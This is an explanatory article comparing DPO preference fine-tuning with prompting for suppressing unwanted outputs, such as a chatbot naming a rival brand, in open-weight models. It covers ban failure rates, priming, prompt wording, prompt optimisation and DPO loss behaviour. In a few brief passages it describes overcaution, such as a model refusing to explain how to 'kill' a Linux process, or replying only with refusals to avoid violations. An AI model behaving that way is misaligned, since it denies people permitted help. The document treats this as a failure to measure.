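# Preference-based fine-tuning versus prompting for suppressing unwanted outputs in open-weight language models

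## Unwanted outputs and the two ways to suppress them

An unwanted output, or invalid generation, is text that a language model produces in breach of a rule its operator has set. Suppose Nike runs a support chatbot and does not want it to discuss Adidas. A customer with wide feet asks what to buy. A reply that lists Nike shoes available in a wide fitting is acceptable, but one that adds that Adidas has a roomier shoe at the price is an unwanted output. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built a dataset from pairs of rivals like these.

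Nike's engineers have two remedies. They can add a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, telling the model not to mention Adidas and to talk about Nike's own shoes if a customer brings it up. Or they can collect many reply pairs like the one above, mark the reply in each pair that follows the rule, and train the model further to make those replies more likely relative to the others. The sentence takes a minute to write and leaves the model unchanged, whereas training changes the model itself and requires data, computing time and access to the model's parameters. Whether training works better than prompting has to be tested, and the answer varies with the kind of output.

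### How a model produces a reply

A language model handles text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's example, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The software then samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit.

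No step in this loop fixes the reply's topic in advance. The chatbot names Adidas because, at some point, the token that begins the name had some probability and was sampled. Suppressing the output means lowering that probability at every point in every conversation where the name might come up. Even if only one reply in a hundred breaks the rule, a chatbot that sends 10,000 replies a day names the competitor about 100 times a day.

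The operator can also adjust the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Nike" at 90% and "Adidas" at 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Adidas" falls to about 1%, and at a temperature of 2 it rises to 25%. Anyone comparing two remedies therefore has to use the same sampling settings for both, or differences in the settings will affect the results. Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness but tends to produce repetitive text, which is also an unwanted output.

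A system prompt acts through these same probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that chat software labels each message with a role: "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the customer's messages, and "assistant" for the model's replies. The software then joins the messages into one sequence, with marker tokens between them, and the model continues it. The ban on Adidas is therefore just part of that sequence. It shifts the probabilities of later tokens because earlier training made replies that follow instructions likely, and no separate mechanism enforces it. The ban must appear in every conversation, where it takes up room in the context window (the limited amount of text the model can process at once), and it must identify what it forbids.

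### Open weights and retraining

Training changes a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn text into next-token probabilities. The developer of a proprietary model keeps its weights private, so customers can write prompts but can otherwise do only what the developer permits. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Google's Gemma 3, and retrain it. They can also measure the exact probability of "Adidas" at any point in a conversation, with and without the instruction, before and after training, and trace which internal parts have changed. Researchers can therefore try both remedies on the same model and study why they differ. Barolo points out that a model with open weights may not have open data. Users often cannot examine the original training text, so the origin of an unwanted output may remain unclear.

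The simplest kind of retraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer collects prompts with good replies and adjusts the weights to make each token of a good reply more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model originally learned through the same next-token prediction, but SFT uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples and normally trains only on the reply's tokens, not the prompt's. For the Nike chatbot, the trainer would use many sample replies that stick to Nike shoes. Replies that bring up Adidas would not appear in the data, so any drop in their probability would be a side effect of making other replies more probable.

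Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Training favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on these pairs, without a separate model to score the responses. Lambert describes SFT as updating the model token by token towards a given text, whereas preference tuning compares whole responses and includes negative feedback, in the form of examples of what to avoid. The chosen response need not be good or even correct, as long as it is better than the rejected one.

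In theory, preference learning suits prohibitions rather well. The customer with wide feet could get any of countless acceptable answers, and no set of samples will cover them all, but it is easy to tell whether a particular answer names Adidas. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes applying SFT and then DPO to a small open-weight model at the Chinese video company Bilibili. It gives much the same rationale, that preference learning is most useful where people can tell better from worse but cannot list all the right answers. However, the two responses in a pair usually differ in more ways than the trainer intends. If the chosen replies are also shorter, more formal or by a different writer, training can act on those differences too.

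People can produce the pairs by comparing a model's replies, but this is slow and expensive. For many rules, a model can generate the pairs more cheaply. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The trainer asks a model for the poem with that condition and then without it, and uses the first poem as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. The training prompt includes the condition. The trainer can also have a model rewrite a bad reply, as Castricato and colleagues did for their forbidden topics.

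Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware, so many users train a low-rank adapter instead, a technique that goes back to *LoRA* (2021). The weights of a model sit in large matrices. The technique freezes these matrices and trains a small correction to each. If $\theta_0$ is a frozen matrix and $x$ its input, the output becomes, in the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026),

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x,$$

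where $\theta_A$ has only $r$ rows and $\theta_B$ only $r$ columns. The number $r$, the rank, is small. A frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 16 for it has 131,072, less than 1% as many. Training starts with $\theta_B$ at zero, so that the adapter has no effect at first. Afterwards the user can add the product $\theta_B\theta_A$ into the frozen matrix, in which case the model runs as fast as before, or keep the adapter as a separate file and load it when needed. Nike could then use the adapter for the support chatbot and the original model for everything else.

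A third remedy is to restrict which tokens the sampling software can choose, leaving the prompt and the weights unchanged. The software can block specific tokens, for instance by setting the probability of "Adidas" to zero at every step. It can also allow only tokens that keep the output in a required form, such as a valid data record. This second technique is called constrained decoding, which Lambert describes as a setting in the software that runs open models. These restrictions enforce rules about tokens almost without fail, but they do little to suppress a topic or a tone.

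### What a comparison has to measure

The obvious measure is the violation rate, the share of generations that contain the unwanted output. It depends on the test questions as much as on the model. Customers' questions about delivery times will rarely elicit the name Adidas, so the test needs conversations that lead towards it. It also needs a baseline, which is the violation rate of the same model on the same conversations with no remedy applied.

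A chatbot can achieve a low violation rate by answering every message with the same apology, which never mentions Adidas. A comparison therefore also has to measure general ability, meaning whether the model still solves problems, answers factual questions and holds a conversation as well as it did before. Researchers usually run standard benchmarks before and after the change. The risk of losing ability is clearest for training, which alters weights that the model uses for every other task. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but a long list of bans may still make replies worse, so the benchmarks are worth running for both methods.

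Over-suppression is the loss of acceptable outputs that resemble the unwanted one. Lambert gives a well-known example from the early chat models. A user asked how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program, and the model declined to explain how to harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert attributes such refusals to the system prompt as well as training, so both prompting and fine-tuning can cause over-suppression. General benchmarks can easily miss the problem because few of their questions come close to the forbidden topic. Measuring it requires a separate test set of harmless prompts that resemble the problematic ones.

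### Outputs a program can check and outputs that need a judge

None of these rates means much unless someone can recognise a violation. For some rules, a few lines of code can do this. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and Graf, 2025) gives the examples of answering only with yes or no and using the word "abrakadabra" at least three times. Code can also check for a banned word. A language-identification program can detect a reply in the wrong language, a counter can detect a phrase that repeats without end, and a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right one) can detect code that fails. Comparing a tool's name with the list of available tools shows whether a model has called one that does not exist. Checks like these take almost no computation and give the same result every time.

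Topic, tone and copied style are harder to detect, because a string search can't determine whether a reply is condescending or imitates a particular novelist. Researchers instead use human readers or, more cheaply, a second language model as a judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) splits the checks in a typical way, using small functions to score formatting, wording and syntax from 0 to 1, and a model judge to score meaning and compliance with business or legal rules from 1 to 10. Human annotators check the judge. *VerIF* (2025) similarly uses code to check "hard" constraints such as keywords and length, and a model to check "soft" ones.

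A program can check only part of Nike's rule. A search for "Adidas" finds the plain cases but misses "the brand with the three stripes". It also flags "I'm afraid I can't discuss Adidas", which may not be a violation, depending on what Nike meant. The program measures a slightly different rule exactly, while the judge measures the intended rule with some error. In preference tuning, the same detector often sorts the training responses into chosen and rejected, so its mistakes affect the trained model as well as the score.

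### Fixed prohibitions and prohibitions stated in the prompt

Nike's ban is a fixed prohibition because it applies to every conversation its chatbot has. A firm that hosts chatbots for a hundred shops needs one model to avoid mentioning Adidas for one client and Nike for another, and to discuss both freely for a site that reviews running shoes. The firm then puts each client's prohibition in that client's system prompt.

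Fixed prohibitions and prohibitions stated in the prompt need different training data. For a fixed prohibition, every pair can reject the same thing, and the prompts need not mention the rule. After training, the operator can delete the rule from the system prompt, so the fair test is the violation rate without it. For prohibitions stated in the prompt, the pairs have to cover many forbidden things, each named in its own system prompt. The model should learn to avoid whatever name the prompt forbids, while staying as likely as before to use that name when no rule forbids it. The violation rate should therefore fall with the rule in the prompt and stay the same without it, and both rates should be measured on names that never occurred in training.

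Training a model on a fixed prohibition can replace the prompt, whereas training it to follow prohibitions stated in the prompt makes prompting work better. Castricato and colleagues chose the second method for their forbidden-topic experiment partly because creating a new dataset and model for every forbidden name would be too expensive. That objection is much weaker for a company that only needs to stop its model from mentioning one rival.

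## How well a prompt can suppress an output

Whether training suppresses an output better than prompting depends heavily on the prompt it is compared with. Many operators write a single sentence forbidding the output, which fails often enough that almost any other method looks good. Better wording, worked examples, reasoning before the answer and automated prompt search can all lower the violation rate, though examples and automated search have made results worse in some experiments.

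### How often a bare ban fails

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested whether an instruction could stop one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from using a single word. The test has 2,500 questions, each with one obvious single-word answer, such as the end of an idiom ("Spill the ___") or a fact ("The capital of France is ___"). Rana kept a question only if a second language model, which never saw the intended answer, gave the same word. Rana then gave Qwen each question with an added instruction not to use that word, such as "Paris", so any other word would comply. Rana drew 16 answers per question, 40,000 in all.

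Rana uses the term semantic pressure for the model's leaning towards the forbidden word before any ban, and writes it as $P_0$. It is the probability that the answer begins with the forbidden word $X$ when the prompt contains no ban:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v \in V(X)} P(t(v) \mid \text{context}) \cdot P(\text{end} \mid \text{context}, t(v))$$

Here $V(X)$ is the set of ways to write the word, with or without capitals and a leading space, and $t(v)$ is the token sequence for one of them, $v$. The first factor is the probability of that sequence. The second is the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris".

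Violations become more common as pressure rises. Rana fitted this curve to the 40,000 answers:

$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76 \cdot P_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the forbidden word's probability without the ban, $P_0$, is 0.1, the bracket is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate with the ban is about 6%. If $P_0$ is 0.9, the bracket is −0.47 and the predicted rate is about 39%. The measured rates were close to these predictions, with 5% of answers breaking the ban where $P_0$ was below 0.2 and 44% where it was 0.8 or more. Individual questions vary widely around the curve, so $P_0$ is better for estimating the failure rate of a class of questions than for predicting the result of any one question.

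At high pressure, the ban reduces how often a word appears from nine times in ten to about four in ten. This is a large drop, but not enough for an operator who needs the word gone. At low pressure, it is hard to find any benefit. Rana counts a question as a failure if the model's answer contains the forbidden word when the software always picks the most likely token. Of the 1,004 questions with $P_0$ below 0.2, 942 were successes, and in these the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.02 on average. In the 62 failures, it raised the probability by 0.41. The two effects roughly cancel out over the whole group.

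These findings cover one model and one-word answers. A 300-token chatbot reply has 300 places where a competitor's name could begin. Even if a prompt banning the name reduced its probability to 0.1% at each place, about a quarter of such replies would contain it.

### Where failures arise in the network

Qwen2.5-7B passes each token through 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier positions, such as the words of the ban, to the current one, and a feed-forward network transforms the information already there. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers passed from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model computes the next-token probabilities from the residual stream. A technique called the logit lens does this final computation early, for example after layer 10, to show which token would be most probable if the model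 stopped there.

Up to layer 21, the logit lens showed almost no probability for the forbidden word, with or without the ban. The word emerged in layers 22 to 27. On high-pressure questions without the ban, its first token reached a probability of about 0.93 by the last layer, whether or not the model obeyed the ban once it was added. With the ban in the prompt, the probability fell to 0.22 in the successes but only to 0.86 in the failures. Rana also measured how much each part of the last layer contributed to the token's score, in units where one point multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7. The feed-forward network added 12.4 points in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Most of the difference therefore came from the feed-forward network's larger contribution in failures.

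These measurements are correlations, so Rana also intervened directly with activation patching. In this method, the model processes the prompt with the ban, but at one layer the researcher replaces the residual stream at the position where the answer starts with a copy from the run without the ban. If that layer carries the ban's effect, the swap should undo it. Swaps in layers 0 to 17 changed nothing, since later layers can still access the ban from its own position in the prompt. In successes, a swap at layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, and one at layer 27 raised it by 0.38. In failures, swaps in the late layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which means the ban had made the word more likely. The result for failures may not be typical, because Rana chose the 250 patched questions evenly across five levels of pressure. Low-pressure failures, where the ban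 backfires most, therefore make up a larger share of the patched failures than of failures in general.

A ban can fail in this way even when the model registers the word "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", with and without "not". The models preferred the right answer in more than 91% of the positive sentences but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding "not" moved the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, but often not far enough to change the answer. Switching off attention from a well-chosen middle or late layer onwards raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the negated sentences from 51% to 68%. In Rana's experiment, by contrast, late attention opposed the forbidden word. Completing a definition is a different task from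 obeying an instruction about one's own answer, so both findings can be right, but they give little reason to expect that one faulty component causes all such failures.

### Whether naming the word makes it more likely

Rana used attention measurements to examine the popular explanation that a ban primes the forbidden word by putting it in the model's context. The model attended more to the forbidden word inside the instruction than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern can't be what separates the two. The first version of the study had classified failures without checking how common their supposed signs were among successes. Rana corrected this and several other errors and reran all the experiments.

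Comparing the word's probability with and without the ban is more informative. The ban raised that probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the word from appearing. In the remaining third, it made little difference. Naming a forbidden word can therefore prime the model to produce it, but most failures result from weak suppression. Rana recommends not naming the word where possible, and leaves testing alternative wordings to later work.

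Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, make a stronger case for priming. They gave nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to gpt-oss-20b, prompts that introduced a topic, added "do not mention X" and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They then measured the probability of X as the next token. X was generally more probable after shorter fillers than after the longest ones, a difference they call rebound. Filler about the same topic produced the most rebound and repeated text the least. In gpt-oss-20b, rebound was minimal or negative.

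The baseline prompts, which have the longest fillers, also contain the ban, so the comparison shows how the word's probability changes with distance from the ban, not the effect of the ban itself. Models tend to repeat recent words, so an instruction to use the word might produce a similar decline. The paper does define a score that compares prompts with and without the ban, but its main rebound results use the long-filler baseline. The measure is also logarithmic, so a rise of three bits multiplies a probability by eight. That could be a rise from one in a million to eight in a million, which no reader would notice. The study did not measure how often the models went on to write the word. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, had not been trained to follow instructions.

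### Bans on newer models

Newer open-weight models still break explicit bans, at widely varying rates. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a list of closely related words. The models described the target word on each of 194 Italian cards, first with no mention of the forbidden words and then with an instruction to avoid them and any word with the same root. Compliance rose from 34.0% to 91.2% for Gemma 3 4B, and from 24.7% to 72.2% for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, so that gpt-oss-20b wrote out its thinking first, 97.4% of descriptions complied. By the same strict standard, compliance was 82% for people who improvised their descriptions and 97.5% for those who had time to think.

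Reasoning may not account for all of the 97.4%, because the researchers used a repetition penalty in the reasoning condition only, to prevent endless loops. Such a penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred, and common implementations include the tokens of the prompt, which contained the forbidden words. That could help explain why the remaining violations in this condition were all related forms and never the listed words themselves. The result is still encouraging for prompts, but a clean test would use the same penalty in both conditions.

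The descriptions also got less useful, which a violation rate alone would not show. Human guessers identified the target from 23% of the descriptions written under the prompted ban, compared with 38% when the software instead blocked the forbidden words during generation. The gap is uncertain because there were only eight annotators. Candussio and colleagues suspect that models under instruction become too cautious and leave out helpful information, whereas blocking a word forces them to find a precise paraphrase.

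Punctuation is a harder case because a long text offers many chances to break the rule. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked models for essays of about 1,000 words and counted the em dashes. The open-weight DeepSeek V3 used 8.66 per thousand words with no restriction, 4.75 when told to avoid markdown formatting, and 1.57 when the prompt also said not to use em dashes. The proprietary GPT-4.1 fell from 11.51 to 3.86, but it used 6.97 per thousand words under the ban when asked for 5,000-word essays. The more recent Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none under the ban, and Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B used none even without it. Freeburg attributes these differences to the training each developer did after the initial next-token training. If that is right, a ban's success depends partly on choices the operator didn't make.

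### Saying what to do instead

Nike could replace "Do not mention Adidas" with "Recommend only shoes from our own range, and if a customer asks about another brand, describe the closest shoe we sell." The second version removes the risk of priming because it never names the competitor, and it gives the model something to write when the name would otherwise come up. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, supports the second advantage. Models played personas with a particular attitude to risk, and the persona also swayed their answers to questions on other matters. An instruction that limited the persona's scope and supplied a default for everything else contained this influence in most of the cases tested, while a plain prohibition did so in few. On one task with a forced choice between two options, however, the instruction with a default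 worked in only three of five cases.

Positive wording is not always best, however. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) worded the same requirement in several ways and used a program to check whether answers complied. Their models included recent open-weight ones such as Qwen 3.6, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across eleven models, 49.5% of answers complied with "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words", and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". But "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words", also a negative instruction, scored 50.1%. In a further test with nine models, a positive sentence with the number at the end scored 36.7%, against 54.9% for the original positive sentence. Length, word order and negation all seem to matter. When the requirement was to reply in a strict data format,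 the ranking reversed, and the "avoid" version did best.

One of their results bears on priming. They asked six models to use a given keyword exactly once. Compliance was 77.4% with the positive wording and 44.3% with the "avoid" wording. In a set of seven models, the failures under the "avoid" wording came mostly from leaving the keyword out. If naming a word in a negative instruction generally primed it, we would expect the models to overuse the keyword instead.

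None of these tests involved a forbidden topic or name, so they don't show which sentence Nike should use. They do show that results from a single wording are a poor measure of what prompting can achieve. Some wordings also changed the ranking of the models, so a wording that works for one model may not work for another.

### Worked examples in the prompt

An operator can also show the model examples of valid replies. This method, few-shot prompting, worked very well in an early study of wrong-language replies, *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024). The study measured the line-level pass rate, the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. In the monolingual test, the user writes in a language such as Arabic and expects a reply in the same language. In the cross-lingual test, an English instruction asks for a reply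 in another language. The table shows the pass rates in percent for Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, before and after its training to follow instructions.

| Examples in the prompt | Base model, monolingual | Base model, cross-lingual | Tuned model, monolingual | Tuned model, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 1.1 | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| One | 94.1 | 90.7 | 68.3 | 82.9 |
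| Five | 99.0 | 95.0 | not tested | not tested |

The base model had often translated the question instead of answering it, and the examples showed it what kind of text should follow. They could not have shown it which language to use, because they were deliberately written in languages other than the one required. That probably also explains why an example made the tuned model's results worse in the monolingual test. The model already answered in the right language almost every time, and the example added an exchange in a different language to the conversation. In the cross-lingual test, where the tuned model did much worse without an example, adding one helped.

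Few people would need this remedy for monolingual chat today. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, also from 2024, passed 99.0% of the monolingual prompts without examples. For other unwanted outputs, examples should likewise help most when the task is otherwise unclear. But any feature of an example can influence the reply, including features the operator never considered, much as accidental differences within a preference pair can influence training.

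### Reminders and checks

Long conversations push the system prompt further from the reply, so operators often repeat the rule near the end. In Rana's test, the ban came one short sentence before the answer, so distance was not the main problem. Marchisio and colleagues found that an instruction about the reply's language worked about equally well at the start and the end of the prompt, with a pass rate of about 85% for the tuned Command R. The rate fell to 69% when the instruction was part of the request, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Giving a rule its own sentence therefore seems to matter more than where the rule appears, at least in single-turn prompts. Repeating a ban also repeats the forbidden word, and none of these experiments tested the effect of that repetition.

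Another option is to check the reply before sending it. The model can review its own draft, or a program can search the draft for the forbidden word and request a new one if the word appears. Suppose 40% of drafts break the rule. If every question carries the same risk, three drafts will all fail only 6.4% of the time. But if the model always fails on 40% of questions and never on the others, new drafts do not help. Rana's questions differed widely in their failure rates, even at similar pressure, so the real benefit would lie somewhere in between. An operator must also weigh the time and computation needed for each extra draft against those needed to train the model once.

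### Automated prompt optimisation

People usually try a handful of prompts and keep the one that looks best, but a program can search much more thoroughly. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the transcripts, scores and any written feedback from the checker, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. To choose which prompt to revise next, it picks at random among the candidates that come top on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on more tasks. This stops it from using all its attempts on small variations of one early success, as could happen if it always revised the prompt with the best average score. GEPA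 finally returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

The researchers compared GEPA with training the weights of Qwen3 8B by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to the same task and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The test scores were as follows.

| Task | Plain prompt | GRPO training | GEPA prompt |
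|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

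GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts) per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. The GRPO runs trained low-rank adapters, but training all the weights gave similar results.

Of these tasks, PUPA comes closest to suppressing an output, since the system must keep private information out of its requests. The optimised prompt beat training on it by five points. On IFBench, the benchmark of checkable instructions by Pyatkin and colleagues, neither method achieved much, and a variant of GEPA that merges parts of different candidates scored 28.2, well below the plain prompt. GRPO learns from scores, whereas preference tuning learns from pairs of responses, so the table does not show how GEPA would compare with DPO. It does show that an unoptimised prompt can score ten points or more below what prompting can achieve.

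*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines the two approaches by alternating reinforcement learning with GEPA, so that the prompt keeps adapting to the changing weights. On a hard version of HoVer, this reached 22.9% accuracy. Optimising the prompt once and then training the weights reached 18.7%, no better than training alone, and a larger budget for the prompt stage did not help (18.5%). The jointly trained prompt and weights had adapted to each other, and replacing that prompt with one optimised for the original model lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%.

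### What a fair prompt baseline requires

Anyone who claims that training suppresses an output better than prompting should first have tried seriously to suppress it with prompts. At a minimum, that means testing several wordings, including some that describe the wanted behaviour without naming the forbidden output, and versions with and without worked examples. If the model can reason before answering, the comparison should also include that setting and report the extra compute it uses.

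Researchers have to choose among these prompts using different conversations from those in the final test. If 20 prompts all have a true violation rate of 5% and a researcher tries each on 200 test conversations, the best will typically show a rate between 2% and 3% by chance alone. Reporting that rate would make prompting look more effective than it is, just as picking the best of 20 trained models on the test set would for training. Similarly, 16 answers to one question are not 16 independent tests. Rana's first version treated them as independent, but the revised version calculates its error margins by resampling whole questions.

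Automated prompt search needs a large enough budget to improve reliably on its starting prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA with a limit of 250 calls returned its five-word starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs. With 1,000 calls, this happened in only 5% of runs, and the average score was 4.8 points higher. A paper that compares training against GEPA on a small budget could therefore be comparing it mostly against the starting prompt. *RLPE* (2026) gives GEPA a fairer test by running it at its highest budget setting, using a strong proprietary model to rewrite the prompts, and selecting the final prompt on the full validation set.

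Training and prompt search should also have comparable resources. *P^2O* (2026) counts every prompt-search call, including calls to the model that proposes revisions and tests on validation data. It compares GRPO at eight rollouts per training example with a combined method that uses six for the weights and two for the prompt. An equivalent comparison for preference tuning would count the responses generated and judged to build the pairs, and would let the prompt optimiser learn from the same examples and violation detector.

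The shared sampling settings should be the ones the operator plans to use, because they can shift the results as much as a change of method. Marchisio and colleagues found that 97.2% of Command R's replies in six languages were free of stray English words when the software always chose the most likely token, compared with 86.5% at a temperature of 1. The trained model should also have a suitable prompt, given what happened in *Learning, Fast and Slow* when weights and prompt did not match, so it makes sense to test it with no rule in the prompt, with the original rule and with a prompt optimised for the new weights.

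Finally, the optimiser's score has to reward useful replies as well as penalise violations, or the search may settle on a prompt that produces only refusals. Preference pairs usually prevent this because the chosen response answers the customer. For the prompt search, a reasonable score would count a reply as successful only if it avoids Adidas and helps the customer with wide feet find a shoe.

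## How training on preference pairs moves a model's probabilities

The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one. This keeps DPO simple and its compute needs low, but it also means that the loss can fall while the model gets worse at giving valid answers.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older approach, a separate model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, the reward $r(x,y)$. Training then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

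$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

on average over the prompts. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means an average over responses sampled from the model. The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The setting $\beta$ is the price of moving.

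This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives a valid answer a probability of 0.30, an invalid one 0.50 and everything else 0.20. Let the reward be −1 for the invalid answer and 0 for the rest, with $\beta = 0.1$. The solution multiplies the invalid answer's probability by $e^{-10}$ and rescales, which leaves the valid answer at 0.60, everything else at 0.40 and the invalid answer at about 0.00005. This is how an ideal suppression would work, since the other responses keep their original proportions.

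Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

They then used the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in Rana's curve. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\ln Z(x)$, so it cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for one pair is

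$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma(\beta M), \qquad M = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $M$ is the margin. Training generates no text, and Lambert's *Lecture 6* implements the core of the loss in four lines of code. The original objective assigns a reward to every response, but a preference pair only provides information about the difference between two responses' rewards. The ideal solution kept "everything else" at its proper share of the probability because its reward was known, but the pairs used in DPO do not determine that share.

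### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how a training step changes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with equal force. The factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ sets the strength of the push for each pair. It starts at 0.5, when the margin is zero. It rises towards 1 if the model comes to favour the rejected response more than the reference model did, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

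The push fades faster when $\beta$ is larger. At a margin of 3.22, the factor is 0.42 if $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 0.17 if $\beta$ is 0.5. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the model near the reference model, because a pair has little further effect on training after a small change. Margins can be much larger for full replies, whose log-probabilities are sums over tokens. If each of 300 tokens contributes 0.1, the margin is 30, and the factor drops to 0.05 even at $\beta = 0.1$.

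The push never reaches zero. A program that searches for "Adidas" always labels a pair the same way, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, and the learning rate and number of training steps limit how far the model moves, as well as $\beta$. Human judges sometimes disagree. If they prefer one response 80% of the time, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta M) = 0.8$, which is a margin of about 14 at $\beta = 0.1$.

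### Two outcomes with the same loss

The table compares the reference model from the example above with two possible results of training it. The loss assumes $\beta = 0.1$.

| Model | Valid answer | Invalid answer | Everything else | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Cured | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.545 |
| Displaced | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 3.22 | 0.545 |

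In the cured model, the valid answer's probability has tripled and the invalid one's has fallen by a factor of about 8.3, which gives a margin of $\ln 25 \approx 3.22$. In the displaced model, the valid answer's probability has halved, but the invalid one's has fallen by a factor of 50, so the margin is again $\ln 25$. The DPO loss is therefore the same for both models, although the cured model gives the valid answer nine times in ten and the displaced model usually gives neither answer. Judged by violation rate alone, the displaced model would even look better, at 1% against 6%.

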